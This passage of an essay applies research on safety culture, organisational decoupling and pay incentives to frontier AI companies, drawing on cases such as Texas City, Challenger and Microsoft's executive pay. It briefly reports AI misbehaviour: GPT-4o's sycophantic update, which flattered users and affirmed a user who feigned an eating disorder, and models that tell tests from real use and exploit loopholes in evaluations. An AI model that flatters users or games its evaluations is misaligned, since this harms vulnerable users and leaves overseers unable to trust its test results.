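| Outside safety audit (1 to 10) | 6.01 → 7.79 | 6.23 → 6.09 |

The audit is the best evidence here. Two outside consultants scored how well each team had protected itself against hazards. They didn't know which supervisors had received feedback, so the workers' mood and the researchers' hopes could not have raised the scores. Teams whose supervisors received feedback gained almost two points relative to the others. But Zohar and Polachek did not count injuries, and they took their final measurements within about two months, so we don't know how long the improvement lasted.

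The feedback encouraged supervisors to discuss safety and production together. A supervisor who spends ten minutes on the schedule and closes with "work safely" shows the team that the schedule matters more. Supervisors are more effective when they name the safety rule that applies to the production problem under discussion. A team leader in an AI company could do the same by discussing a model's unfinished safety tests in the meeting that sets its launch date, rather than in a separate safety meeting.

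These experiments show that supervisors can change how safely a team works, but are much less informative about chief executives. *Improving safety climate and behavior through a multifaceted intervention* (Bronkhorst, Tummers and Steijn) found only a handful of studies that had tried to improve safety climate, and most of them concentrated on how supervisors deal with employees. Researchers also can't easily assign chief executives to companies at random.

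Zohar and Luria (2005), in *Multilevel model of safety climate*, found that a company's overall safety climate affected behaviour entirely through the climate in each work group. Safety climate also varied between groups in the same company, because supervisors had some discretion over how they applied company policy. On this evidence, a chief executive's concern for safety affects workers' behaviour only if it changes what supervisors do. In the refinery, years of concern at the top had done little until someone measured the supervisors' conversations and the supervisors' managers followed up.

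### When better-led teams report more errors

In the 1990s Amy Edmondson, now a professor at Harvard Business School, studied medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected the better-led units to have fewer errors. Instead, the units whose nurses rated their managers and colleagues more highly had more recorded errors.

A research assistant who did not know the error figures then observed and interviewed staff in the units. Nurses in some units talked openly about mistakes and treated them as chances to learn, while nurses in others kept quiet for fear of blame. Edmondson concluded that the better-led units were probably reporting more of their errors. Her later work made "psychological safety" a standard term for a team's shared belief that its members can admit mistakes, ask questions and raise concerns without being punished or humiliated.

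Eight units are too few to settle much, but other evidence also suggests that people hide accidents. *Safety Climate and Injuries* (Beus, Payne and colleagues, 2010) cites a US government audit suggesting that up to two-thirds of workplace injuries and illnesses go unreported, partly because workers fear discipline or losing a bonus. A harsh manager could therefore improve the injury figures without making anyone safer. This is another reason to give weight to the 2014 audit, which did not depend on workers' willingness to report.

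Ranking AI companies by the number of incidents they disclose has the same problem. A company that discloses twenty incidents may have worse systems than one that discloses two, or it may search more thoroughly and hide fewer of the incidents it finds. To interpret the numbers, an outsider needs to know how each company searches for incidents and what happens to the employees who report them.

### Texas City and the 737 MAX

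On 23 March 2005, workers restarting a unit at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, overfilled a tower with flammable liquid. The liquid escaped and formed a cloud of vapour, which exploded, killing 15 people and injuring about 180. The refinery's personal-injury rate had looked good beforehand, but that rate mostly reflects slips, falls and similar accidents, which have different causes from an explosion. Engineers call the prevention of fires, explosions and toxic releases "process safety". It depends on things like maintenance, working instruments and sound start-up procedures.

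BP appointed an independent panel under James Baker, a former US secretary of state, to examine safety culture at its five American refineries. In 2007, the panel reported that BP's leaders had failed to provide effective leadership on process safety and had mistaken falling injury rates for a sign that process safety was acceptable. The panel did not investigate the cause of the explosion.

This is consistent with Zohar's experiments. BP's leaders had emphasised personal safety, and the organisation responded by improving the figures they watched, but those figures measured the wrong hazard. An AI company could make the same mistake if its leaders saw a chatbot's rate of offensive answers fall and concluded that the company was also getting better at preventing a model from escaping its test environment.

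Two Boeing 737 MAX planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system called MCAS, which Boeing had left out of the pilots' manual, repeatedly pushed the nose down. According to *Unsafe at any AUC*, by Joshua Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress many safety activities around this system. Boeing argued to regulators that the system's successful use on a military tanker, the KC-46, was enough evidence that it was safe. But the MAX version differed in important ways, such as relying on one sensor at a time, while the tanker's version compared two.

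The system's record on the tanker was evidence about a different design in a different aircraft. AI companies risk the same error when they cite an earlier model's good record to support a new model that can do more or works with less supervision. Boeing's managers needed to know what the engineers and test pilots knew about the design, and to be willing to delay the aircraft because of it. They could not have discovered the problem from factory injury rates or from a survey asking mechanics whether their supervisor insisted on safety glasses.

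Disasters are an imperfect guide to the effect of leadership, because investigators examine the companies where something went wrong. They may never examine a company with equally poor leadership and better luck. The Baker panel found serious weaknesses at all five refineries, yet only one had suffered an explosion on this scale. Poor leadership probably raises the risk of disaster, but we can't tell from these cases by how much.

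### Why leaders cannot simply install a safety culture

Kroll and colleagues caution chief executives against trying to create a safety culture just by commissioning a survey, running a training course and appointing an official critic, because culture grows out of an organisation's history and its distribution of power.

They do not deny that particular practices can help. Some kinds of team training improve safety by helping people speak across ranks. But an employee's permission to object is worth little unless the organisation has decided beforehand that it will accept a short-term loss to avoid a catastrophe. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986, a few engineers warned repeatedly that it was too cold to launch. They were able to speak, and the launch went ahead anyway. (Years of flying with damaged seals had made the damage seem normal, a process that sociologists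 call the normalisation of deviance.)

An official critic can fail in a similar way. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which a team member playing devil's advocate had limited effect when the others knew the dissent was only a role. A critic also needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some influence over the decision. Without these, appointing one may make a company look more careful than it is.

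Leaders can also discourage bad news without forbidding it. Silicon Valley Bank's risk staff ran a test showing that the bank was vulnerable to rising interest rates, and the bank responded by changing its model's assumptions. The bank collapsed about two and a half years later, after rates had risen. At Meta, the chief operating officer once had a personal conference room named "Only Good News". The name may have been a joke, but employees with bad news would have noticed it.

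Kroll and colleagues' most useful example for AI companies is the error budget, which engineers often use when running large online services. It limits how much failure, such as downtime, a service may have. If a service exceeds the limit, the team can delay new features until it is reliable again. The limit works because senior managers accepted it in advance, so engineers don't have to argue for it before every launch. Managers can often still override it, but the practice deliberately makes this difficult and requires a written review afterwards.

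A pause commitment in a frontier safety framework has much the same form as an error budget. But downtime is easy to measure and quickly annoys paying customers, so a company has commercial reasons to respect an error budget. A dangerous capability is harder to measure, and the people it threatens may not be customers. Kroll and colleagues expect companies to need outside pressure, such as regulation, where safety conflicts with their interests.

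### How far the findings carry over to AI

Evidence from older industries suggests that employees at AI companies will probably notice which goals their managers pursue under pressure, and work accordingly. There is little reason to expect engineers there to behave differently from people in other organisations. The effect may be larger or smaller, though, because the correlations and experiments come from workplaces that differ from AI companies in several ways.

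An AI engineer who skips a test mostly puts strangers at risk, and so has less personal reason to be careful than the factory workers Zohar surveyed, whose own safety was at stake. Edmondson's hospital is a closer comparison because the nurses' mistakes harmed patients, and even there fear of blame kept people quiet.

The factories also gave up fairly little for safety, and Zohar and Luria could assure senior managers that the new habits had not reduced productivity. A frontier AI company that delays a model may lose customers and investors to a rival, and the dairy workers who wedged their doors open gave up on safety when far less was at stake. Feedback to supervisors might well persuade a team to complete its tests, but it is much less likely to persuade a board to give up a year's revenue.

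The worst harms are rare, which makes it hard to learn from experience. Suppose, for illustration, that a badly led AI company has a 1% chance of causing a disaster each year, and that good leadership halves it. If five well-led and five badly led companies operated for ten years, there would be a 47% chance that none of them had a disaster. Anyone who looked only at disasters would then conclude that leadership made no difference. Minor injuries were common in Zohar's plants, so researchers could compare them within months.

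AI companies can count smaller failures, such as successful attempts to get past a model's safeguards, but Texas City suggests that these may not rise and fall with the risk of a catastrophe. Tests are also becoming less dependable. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Unlike a factory's guard rail, a model may therefore behave differently when it is being checked.

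Kroll and colleagues would object that this overstates AI's novelty. They think traditional ideas about safety still apply to AI, and that speculation about hypothetical future systems distracts from how organisations create risk now. They are persuasive about organisations, because rushed schedules and suppressed warnings are no less dangerous when the product is new. But the approach they recommend depends heavily on learning from failures and near misses, and a company building a system with new abilities may have few relevant ones to learn from.

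Direct evidence about leadership at AI companies is scarce. The International AI Safety Report, guided by more than 100 experts, covers risk-management practices and technical safeguards in detail but has no separate section on leadership or safety culture. In a foreword, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, described the world's frameworks for managing AI risk as immature, with "limited quantitative benchmarks and significant evidence gaps".

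Akben and Coyne (2026), in *Measuring AI Leadership*, developed a questionnaire on how leaders guide work that involves AI, including whether they enforce ethical limits when doing so requires sacrifices. They tested it on 601 leaders and found that it helped to predict outcomes such as AI risk management. But they measured leadership and outcomes at the same time, a weakness shared by much of the older research, and their study concerns organisations that use AI rather than the few that build the most capable models.

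A frontier AI company could produce better evidence fairly cheaply by copying the 2014 experiment. It could choose half of its team leaders at random and show them how often they mention safety when they discuss deadlines. Outside reviewers who don't know which teams took part could then judge how thoroughly each team tested its models. The experiment would show whether the company's stated concern for safety had reached the people doing the work, though not whether the chief executive would cancel a profitable launch.

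## Why does practice drift away from stated values?

Zohar's experiments showed that supervisors can bring daily work closer to a company's safety policy. But employees can also gradually stop following a policy that their organisation keeps on paper. Sociologists have studied this drift for half a century, and their explanations rarely depend on anyone lying.

A hypothetical example makes these explanations easier to compare. An AI company releases a chatbot that gives users dangerous advice, and newspapers report it. The company then publishes a rule that four reviewers must approve every model before release. The reviewers hold back the first model they see for two weeks, until engineers repair a faulty filter. Two years later, the review is just a form that a product manager fills in on the afternoon before a launch.

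### From a gate to a meeting

Meyer and Rowan's *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977) introduced the idea of decoupling, a lasting gap between formal policies and daily work. It argues that organisations adopt many procedures because the public, the courts and the professions expect them, whether or not the procedures help with the work. An organisation without them looks negligent and finds it harder to win support. But general rules often suit particular jobs badly, and outside groups may demand contradictory rules. Enforcing every rule would disrupt the work, and inspecting it closely would create a public record of failures, so managers keep the rules, inspect lightly and let employees settle the conflicts informally.

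In the example, the sales team promises customers a launch date. The reviewers need three weeks to test the model but get only one. The rule stays in place and the reviewers still have to sign, but the company now invites them to the launch meeting, where they describe their concerns and the product manager decides which ones to fix before the date. The reviewers nearly always sign because they want colleagues to keep listening to them.

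Meyer and Rowan describe several signs of decoupling. Managers stay away from the work, goals become vague, and information about results disappears. They wrote that hospitals treat patients rather than cure them, and try to ignore data on cure rates. An observer could ask an AI company for a list of the models that reviewers had rejected or sent back, and it would be a bad sign if nobody had kept one.

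The theory suggests that decoupling is more likely when outsiders find it hard to judge what an organisation produces. Customers and governments can inspect a car, but they can't easily inspect what a school leaver has learned, and a model's safety is closer to the second case.

Meyer and Rowan offered a theory but did not test it. Westphal and Zajac, in *Explaining Institutional Decoupling*, later examined share buybacks, which outsiders could count. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many large American corporations adopted plans to buy back their own shares, partly to show investors that managers were under control. Some never bought the shares, and this was more likely at companies whose top executives had more power over the board.

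### How exceptions become normal

Employees who have decoupled a policy from their work usually know, if they stop to think, that they aren't following it. The sociologist Diane Vaughan identified a different process, the normalisation of deviance, in which people believe they are following the policy. For *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), she studied why NASA launched the shuttle despite engineers' warnings. She found that managers had largely followed the rules, though she had expected to find that they had broken them under pressure.

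The shuttle's booster rockets were not designed to tolerate any damage to the rubber seals in their joints. When an early flight came back with a damaged seal, engineers analysed it, decided that the joint still had a margin of safety and recorded the risk as acceptable. The next flights returned safely, which seemed to confirm the analysis, and engineers judged later damage against what they had already accepted. *Owning Ethics* (Metcalf, Moss and boyd, 2019) quotes Vaughan's conclusion that engineers and managers had defined the situation in a way that let them "carry on as if nothing was wrong". Those who objected on the night before the Challenger launch were arguing against years of official acceptance. *Unsafe at any AUC* points out that the people who knew about the seals were also scattered across many teams at NASA and its contractors.

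Suppose the invented company's rule allows a model's safety filter to fail in at most 2% of tests. A new model fails in 2.5%, and the reviewers judge most of the failures trivial and grant an exception. The next three models fail in 3.1%, 3.9% and 4.9% of tests, and each time the reviewers compare the result with the model already on sale and grant another exception. Every exception is small and has a sensible written justification, yet the latest model fails more than twice as often as the rule allows. Four releases without serious harm would be weak evidence of safety, because even if each had a 10% chance of causing such harm, all four would pass without it about two times in three.

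An observer can detect this drift by comparing each exception with the original limit instead of the previous exception. Another sign of drift is the company eventually raising the limit to match what it has been doing.

Metcalf and colleagues thought technology companies were in a worse position than NASA, which at least had a clear list of intolerable losses, such as the crew or the vehicle. AI companies have since set some such limits in their frontier safety frameworks. But the vague wording that Stelling and colleagues found in those frameworks leaves plenty of room for exceptions.

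### From a meeting to a form

Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American employers responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work but left unclear what employers had to do to comply. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and grievance procedures, which signalled that they took the law seriously. In *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992), Edelman used a survey of 346 organisations to trace how these arrangements spread. She and her colleagues later found that judges increasingly accepted the existence of such procedures as evidence of fair treatment, often without asking whether they worked. Through this symbolic compliance, employers had helped to define what obeying the law meant.

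In a hypothetical case, a new law requires AI developers to carry out an "appropriate" safety review before each release. The company's lawyers want proof that a review took place, so they replace the review meeting with a 40-question form. Other companies copy the form, and consultants start to sell it. An inspector with dozens of companies to visit starts by checking that the form is complete, and after a while checks little else. Product managers learn which answers avoid follow-up questions.

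The sign of this drift is a file that records every step but contains no evidence of what the steps changed, together with an official who accepts it. There are already traces of this in AI. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 161 studies of people who develop AI products. The few studies that looked closely at regulated fields, such as finance, hiring and healthcare, found that organisations often formally required fairness testing but rarely assigned it to people with the expertise to do it.

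Vague laws can also have the opposite effect. *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (Rakova, Yang and colleagues, 2021) cites research on corporate privacy in which companies relied on the judgement of their own privacy specialists because external requirements were unclear. Those specialists gained power and independence as a result. The effect of a vague law may therefore depend largely on who interprets it inside the company. California's SB-53, which leaves it unclear what counts as violating a safety framework, could produce either outcome.

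### When everyone fills in the form honestly

Suppose the chief executive discovers how careless the reviews have become and orders staff to complete the form properly, and they do. Practice matches policy again, but the models may be no safer, because most of the form's 40 questions concern offensive language and the new model's main danger is that it can help users break into computer systems.

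Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, call this a gap between means and ends. Organisations face growing pressure to be transparent and to follow their own policies. Bromley and Powell therefore argue that the gap between policy and practice gets too much attention. They argue that organisations now more often have a different problem, with greater consequences, which is that they faithfully use methods that don't achieve their purpose. This problem also wastes effort, because organisations add structures, reform themselves endlessly and divert resources from their main goals. The invented company might add a second form to check the first, redesign both after every incident and move two of its testers into administration.

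In a 2023 study by Deng and colleagues, many practitioners ran every fairness measure in a software toolkit without understanding what the measures meant, then used the ones they had picked to justify their model. They had carried out the tests, but the results could not justify the model. BP made a similar mistake when it relied on injury rates before the Texas City explosion.

A company with this problem tends to report its efforts, such as hours of testing or numbers of staff trained, and has little to report about their effects. *How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) draws a similar distinction in recommending that researchers on corporate responsibility shift their focus from whether companies carry out their programmes to how those programmes affect the environment and society.

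### Interviews inside technology companies

Technology companies began hiring many people to work on AI ethics in the late 2010s, after a series of scandals over personal data and biased software. Metcalf and colleagues interviewed 17 people who did this work, most of them team leaders or senior specialists at companies with more than 1,000 employees. The researchers called these workers "ethics owners", after the corporate habit of saying someone "owns" a project.

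Ethics owners had to bring outside criticism into the company while working within its usual assumptions. Their colleagues tended to believe that talented engineers could judge the harm their products might do, that technology could solve most problems and that the market would reward the best solution. These beliefs favoured checklists and software tools, which were familiar to engineers and did not threaten launches. Processes that nobody enforced were also easy to skip. One research leader explained that if a process seemed to be a roadblock without value, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to".

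Rakova and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Fourteen of them worked on responsible AI alone rather than in a team, and eleven did so as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most said their organisations acted only under outside pressure. Some got their managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem.

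At a workshop that Rakova and colleagues held afterwards, several groups proposed that people at many levels, from ordinary employees to board members, should be able to veto an AI system without being overruled. Few companies would go so far, since one mistaken objection could end a useful product. But the proposal shows that participants, who could already argue against a system, thought they lacked the power to stop one.

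*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) examines how ethics staff try to persuade product teams. The researchers contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, most of them current or former ethics staff. Many others declined, some because of non-disclosure agreements. Product teams were usually friendly to the ethics staff and often agreed with them, but the ethics staff had no authority to require changes. One interviewee avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered instead to help teams make a better product. Others tried to win over the most influential person on a team.

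This sometimes worked, but less well close to a launch or when a change threatened the targets managers used to judge a team. Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships that ethics staff relied on (one intern had three bosses in three months).

Ali and colleagues also spoke to a director at a large company who did not work on ethics. He said he had never needed to consult the fairness team because launches were reviewed and had their own metrics, and problems rarely came up in such a well-managed company. Yet academics had repeatedly criticised the company's algorithms for racial bias. He may have been sincere, since Meyer and Rowan would expect a formal review process to reassure people inside an organisation as well as outside it.

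These three studies describe the industry before the current generation of AI models, and some things have improved since. Deng and colleagues, whose review covers research up to August 2025, found that responsible-AI work became more formal from about 2023. More companies had specialist staff, internal audits and routine fairness tests. Good documentation counted towards some employees' performance targets. One researcher interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, and they reported that people had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

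Even so, more than 120 of the 161 studies mentioned that companies often gave this work a lower priority than other AI development. Practitioners in several studies feared that their reviews were turning into box-ticking. Companies that add procedures may be giving reviews more power to block a release, or they may only be adding paperwork. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft, so its positive findings call for some caution, though the review is not flattering to the industry.

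Some newer research is closer to the work of frontier companies. *Organization Matters* (2025) draws on the experiences of red teamers, who attack generative AI models to find their weaknesses. It reports that resources, the division of tasks and competing priorities all affect how well this testing works. It also notes that companies have a strong reason to keep the results private, because the results could damage their reputations. *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers* (2025) looks at product managers, who have to deal with gaps between principle and practice but whom researchers have rarely studied. Ali and colleagues' interviewees had said that product managers controlled the time and money for ethics work.

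All this evidence has limits. Researchers often found interviewees through other interviewees, and people frustrated with their employers may have been keener to talk. Of the 161 studies in the review, only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments. The three older interview studies don't name their companies, so readers can't tell whether they include any frontier developers.

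Most of the research is also about fairness, privacy and transparency. Severe risks may get more attention at a frontier company whose leaders worry about them. That would help with the lack of leadership support that ethics staff complained about. But a leader's concern would not by itself stop exceptions from accumulating or make a bad test informative.

### Ethics washing or a promise that grows teeth

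Critics explain the gap between words and practice more harshly, saying that companies invent or exaggerate a concern for ethics to look responsible. They call this "ethics washing", after "greenwashing". Interviews by Metcalf and colleagues give some support to the charge. One engineer said that in some cases "the appearance of effort matters more than results". Metcalf and colleagues also regularly heard people at industry events present ethics work as self-regulation that would keep the government away.

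Ali and colleagues consider ethics washing too simple an explanation. Ethics staff changed some products, though not consistently, and a few companies introduced compulsory assessments that could send a sensitive product to a committee for approval. A company that only wanted to appear ethical would have little reason to do this.

In *CSR as Aspirational Talk* (2013), an essay on corporate social responsibility, Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that companies should be free to announce ideals they do not yet live up to, because the announcement can help bring the change about. Employees and critics can hold a company to an ideal it has declared. Companies would lose this pressure if they could announce only what they already did.

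Meyer and Rowan had also noticed that promising reform makes an organisation's present arrangements look illegitimate. They saw this as a drawback for the organisation, whereas Christensen and his co-authors see the embarrassment as useful.

In the example, a new engineer reads the published rule and asks at a planning meeting why no reviewer has approved the next model. The engineer can cite the rule instead of offering only an opinion. A journalist asks the same question a week later. The chief executive can withdraw the rule in public or give the reviewers back their power.

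This account of how talk could bind a company is persuasive, but it depends on people who can see the gap and are free to mention it. The non-disclosure agreements that kept people from speaking to Ali and colleagues weaken the pressure such people can apply. The history of responsible AI partly fits the theory, because companies published principles first and built procedures later. But privacy laws and the EU's AI Act arrived during the same years, and many practitioners credited regulation for their employers' interest, so nobody can say how much the principles would have achieved alone.

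Some companies probably fake their commitments while others drift from them without meaning to, and the same company may do each at different times. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews with people inside and outside 17 multinational corporations. It found that companies under identical pressure departed from their stated policies in different ways and for different reasons. Deliberate pretence was associated with outsiders knowing much less than the company did. Where outsiders wanted conflicting things, managers tended to muddle through without any plan to deceive. Frontier AI companies face both conditions, because they know far more about their models than the public does and have to satisfy customers who want fewer restrictions as well as critics who want more.

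Outsiders can't directly know what a chief executive intends, but some records would help them distinguish ethics washing from an aspiration that has begun to constrain the company's decisions.

| What to examine | Suggests ethics washing | Suggests an aspiration that binds |
|---|---|---|
| The gap over several years | Statements become grander while practice stays the same | Practice moves towards the original statement |
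| Decisions about models | Reviews never change a model or a launch date | Reviews lead to delays, redesigns or cancellations |
| Disputes inside the company | Quoting the policy makes no difference | Employees quote the policy and sometimes win |
| Resources | Publicity grows faster than the review team | Reviewers get the time and staff that the policy implies |
| Changes to the policy | The company weakens it quietly, after breaking it | The company announces and explains changes before acting on them |

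Changed decisions are the most useful evidence, because they are hard to produce without a working review. But companies rarely talk about the products they chose not to launch, as Metcalf and colleagues observed, so outsiders may not see a good record. A review that never blocks a launch may still be useful. Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that their advice worked best early in a project, when a team could still change direction without missing a deadline. A company that consulted its reviewers at that stage might have few late conflicts to report. An observer should ask for evidence of early design changes as well as delayed launches.

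It makes little difference to people who rely on the review whether the company is pretending or trying and failing to do it properly, since the model is equally untested. But the remedies differ. Penalties for false statements might deter a company that never intended its reviewers to block anything, but they would do much less for a company whose reviewers need three weeks and keep getting one. That company has to let its reviewers finish before it promises customers a release date.

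## How do money, competition and pay weigh on safety decisions?

Giving reviewers more time usually means releasing a model later. Until then the company earns nothing from the model, customers may buy from a rival, and managers who promised an earlier date may lose part of a bonus. The prospect of these losses can lead a company to shorten a review even when everyone involved cares about safety.

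### Rewarding the part of the job that is easy to measure

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied jobs made up of several tasks, only some of which an employer can measure. One of their examples is a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores. Critics of such pay argue that a fixed salary would be better, because a teacher paid by test scores will spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity and creative thinking. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed mathematically that these critics can be right.

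An engineer at an AI company is in a similar position. Everyone can see whether a model launched on time, but safety work is much harder to measure. Let *a* be the engineer's effort on shipping the model and *b* the effort on safety. Suppose the cost to the engineer, in tiredness and lost time, is:

½(a² + b²) + 0.5ab

The squares mean that each extra unit of effort is harder than the one before. The last term makes the two tasks substitutes, because effort on one makes effort on the other more tiring. The engineer works more on each task until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in, which gives two equations:

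reward for shipping = a + 0.5b

reward for safety = b + 0.5a

"Reward" here means everything the engineer gains from an extra unit of effort, including pay, praise and the satisfaction of doing the job well.

| Reward for shipping | Reward for safety | Effort on shipping | Effort on safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 1.25 | 1.17 | 0.67 |

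When the company raises the reward for shipping from 1 to 1.5, safety effort halves, even though safety work is worth as much to the engineer as before. Total effort rises from 1.33 to 1.67, so a manager would see a team working harder. At a reward of 2, the engineer stops working on safety.

One remedy, shown in the bottom row, is to raise the reward for safety as well. But the company then has to measure safety work, and if it just counts completed tests, engineers will have a reason to run a lot of easy ones. The other remedy is to reduce the reward for shipping. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that when an important task is impossible to measure, a fixed wage can be the best contract even if the employer has good measures of everything else. They suggest this is why home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can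 check quality more easily.

A fixed wage works only if people will do some of the work that isn't measured without extra pay. That is plausible for engineers who took the job because they worry about AI, but less plausible for a team hired to win a market.

An employer can also give the measurable tasks to one person and the rest to another, which is roughly what a company does when it sets up a separate safety team. But whoever sets the launch date still has to weigh both kinds of work, and the ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed could not require changes to a product. The theory is therefore a reason to look closely at how the company pays the person who sets the date.

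### Why two companies may both release early

Competition can produce the same result even if a company pays its own staff sensibly. In an invented example, two companies each have a model that needs three more months of testing. They are competing for $1 billion in profit, which they will split equally if they release at the same time. If only one releases early, it gets $800 million. Releasing before testing is finished costs a company $200 million on average in repairs, lawsuits and lost customers.

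| The company's own profit | Its rival waits | Its rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| It waits | $500 million | $200 million |
| It releases early | $600 million | $300 million |

If an AI company earns $100 million more by releasing early, whatever its rival does, and the rival faces the same choice, both release early. Each then earns $300 million, although each would have earned $500 million if both had waited.

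Releasing early wins a company $300 million of extra sales in either case. Both companies would wait if carelessness cost them more than $300 million on average, or if being first were worth less than $200 million. Real companies also compete repeatedly, so one may wait in the hope that its rival will wait next time. This works only if each can tell whether the other really finished its tests.

A chief executive in this position has good reason to ask the whole industry to slow down. Amodei did so in September 2026, and MyJoyOnline reports that Altman, Hassabis and Musk applauded. Their support may well be sincere, but a purely selfish company would applaud too, because in the example every company would be better off if all of them waited. OpenAI also said it was working on voluntary standards with other laboratories, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

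Altman acknowledged that safety tests and monitoring are expensive but said they were worth the cost. Competition was one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its pause commitment. Governments can face competitive pressure too. President Trump rejected a slowdown because, as Business Today quotes him, "whoever wins AI, wins".

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. One user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations, and ChatGPT replied, "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger". *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits this exchange to Bloomberg.

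OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how an update made a model more flattering. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI scores a model's answers on several things, such as whether they are correct, safe and liked by users. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them, and OpenAI believes that the new score, along with other changes, weakened the main score, which had been limiting flattery. The problem resembles paying teachers by test results, because thumbs-up ratings are easier to measure than the honesty of advice.

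Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests of things like maths, coding and conversation. People also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small share of users and compares the results. But some of OpenAI's expert testers noticed a change in tone and style and said that the model "felt" slightly off. Nobody had specifically asked them to look for flattery, and no test before launch measured it, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time.

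OpenAI based its decision on the numbers, and later called this "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was misbehaving. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI then promised to treat faults such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates. The promise to block launches matters most because it lets testers stop a model over a problem they can't yet measure. To know whether the company has kept this promise, an outsider would need to see a later launch delayed because testers had doubts.

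OpenAI's account of overriding its expert testers does not mention revenue or a rival's launch date, so it is not evidence that money drove the decision. It does show how a company can override its own experts when all its measurements contradict them. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing the testers' warning, even though doing so made its decision look worse.

### What Microsoft pays its leaders for

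GeekWire reports that Microsoft based part of its executives' pay on security for the first time in the year to June 2025, after a series of high-profile security breaches. Microsoft's *Notice of Annual Shareholders Meeting and Proxy Statement 2025* (2025) shows how much of their pay depended on it.

Nadella's target cash bonus was $7.5 million. Revenue and operating profit determined 70% of it, and security 10%. The directors scored Nadella 140 out of a possible 200 on security, which earned him $1.05 million, or about 1% of his total pay of $96.4 million.

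Most of his pay came in shares, with a target value of $50 million. The number of shares he receives depends on revenue growth in cloud computing, consumer services and Xbox, and then on Microsoft's shareholder returns compared with those of other large American companies. If revenue growth exactly met its targets, shareholder returns alone could put the award anywhere from $37.5 million to $75 million, before any change in the share price. The security score could change his bonus by at most $1.5 million.

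In terms of multitask theory, Microsoft slightly raised the reward for security and kept a far larger one for growth. The larger reward also depended partly on security, because a serious breach could drive away customers and lower the share price. The new measure may also have mattered because senior managers learned from it that the board would be asking about security.

The directors justified the score largely by effort. They cited work equivalent to 34,000 full-time engineers and progress on all six parts of a security programme, but didn't say in their published summary whether breaches became rarer. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*, reports that Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million the following year, and that a 5% drop in Xbox content revenue had reduced his cash bonus.

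All the security indicators Microsoft lists concern cybersecurity, and none covers whether an AI model is safe to release. The directors gave some credit for responsible AI when they scored Nadella on culture and when they assessed Brad Smith, the company's president, but it had no weight of its own.

A bonus for model safety would be hard to design. Paying executives for a low number of reported incidents would discourage them from looking for any, much as fear of blame kept nurses quiet in Edmondson's hospital study. A board could instead make part of the bonus depend on outside testers finishing their work before each launch. It could also recover executives' pay if the company broke its own safety framework. Microsoft's policy already lets it do this after misconduct or a correction to its accounts.

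### Capital needs and share listings

Frontier AI companies have to pay for data centres long before they know what a new model will earn. Microsoft could afford to invest over $88 billion in the year to June 2025 because it made an operating profit of $128.5 billion. A company without profits on that scale has to borrow or sell shares, and its lenders and investors expect growth.

Suppose an AI company pays $2 billion a month for computing power and expects its next model to bring in $1.5 billion a month. A three-month delay for testing would cost it $4.5 billion in revenue, and it would still have to pay $6 billion for computing power. A company with plenty of cash could survive that, but one that had to raise money in the same quarter might decide that the testing it had already done was good enough.

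A planned share listing adds to the pressure, because it sets a date by which investors will judge the company's growth. Founders and employees who own shares gain from a high price. But listing also requires a company to disclose more. Outsiders know how Microsoft calculates Nadella's bonus because American law requires listed companies to publish such details, which private companies generally don't have to do. OpenAI's decision not to list in 2026 removed one source of pressure but delayed that disclosure.

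### Do markets already reward safety?

Mark Zuckerberg (2026) argued in a post on X on 15 September that commercial pressure mostly favours safety. In his view, people will not want AI agents that fail to do what they ask, so companies have a strong incentive to make their models more aligned. He added that companies face "significant liability" if their models cause harm. He expects trust and alignment to set the best products apart, and companies that neglect them to fall behind.

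Zuckerberg's example was Meta's Muse system. The company held it back for several months to work on safety and security, without waiting for its rivals to agree to do the same. He called the delay "clearly the right thing for people and for us". If the delay was good for Meta's business, it is an example of the market working as he describes, but it is also weaker evidence that Meta is unusually careful.

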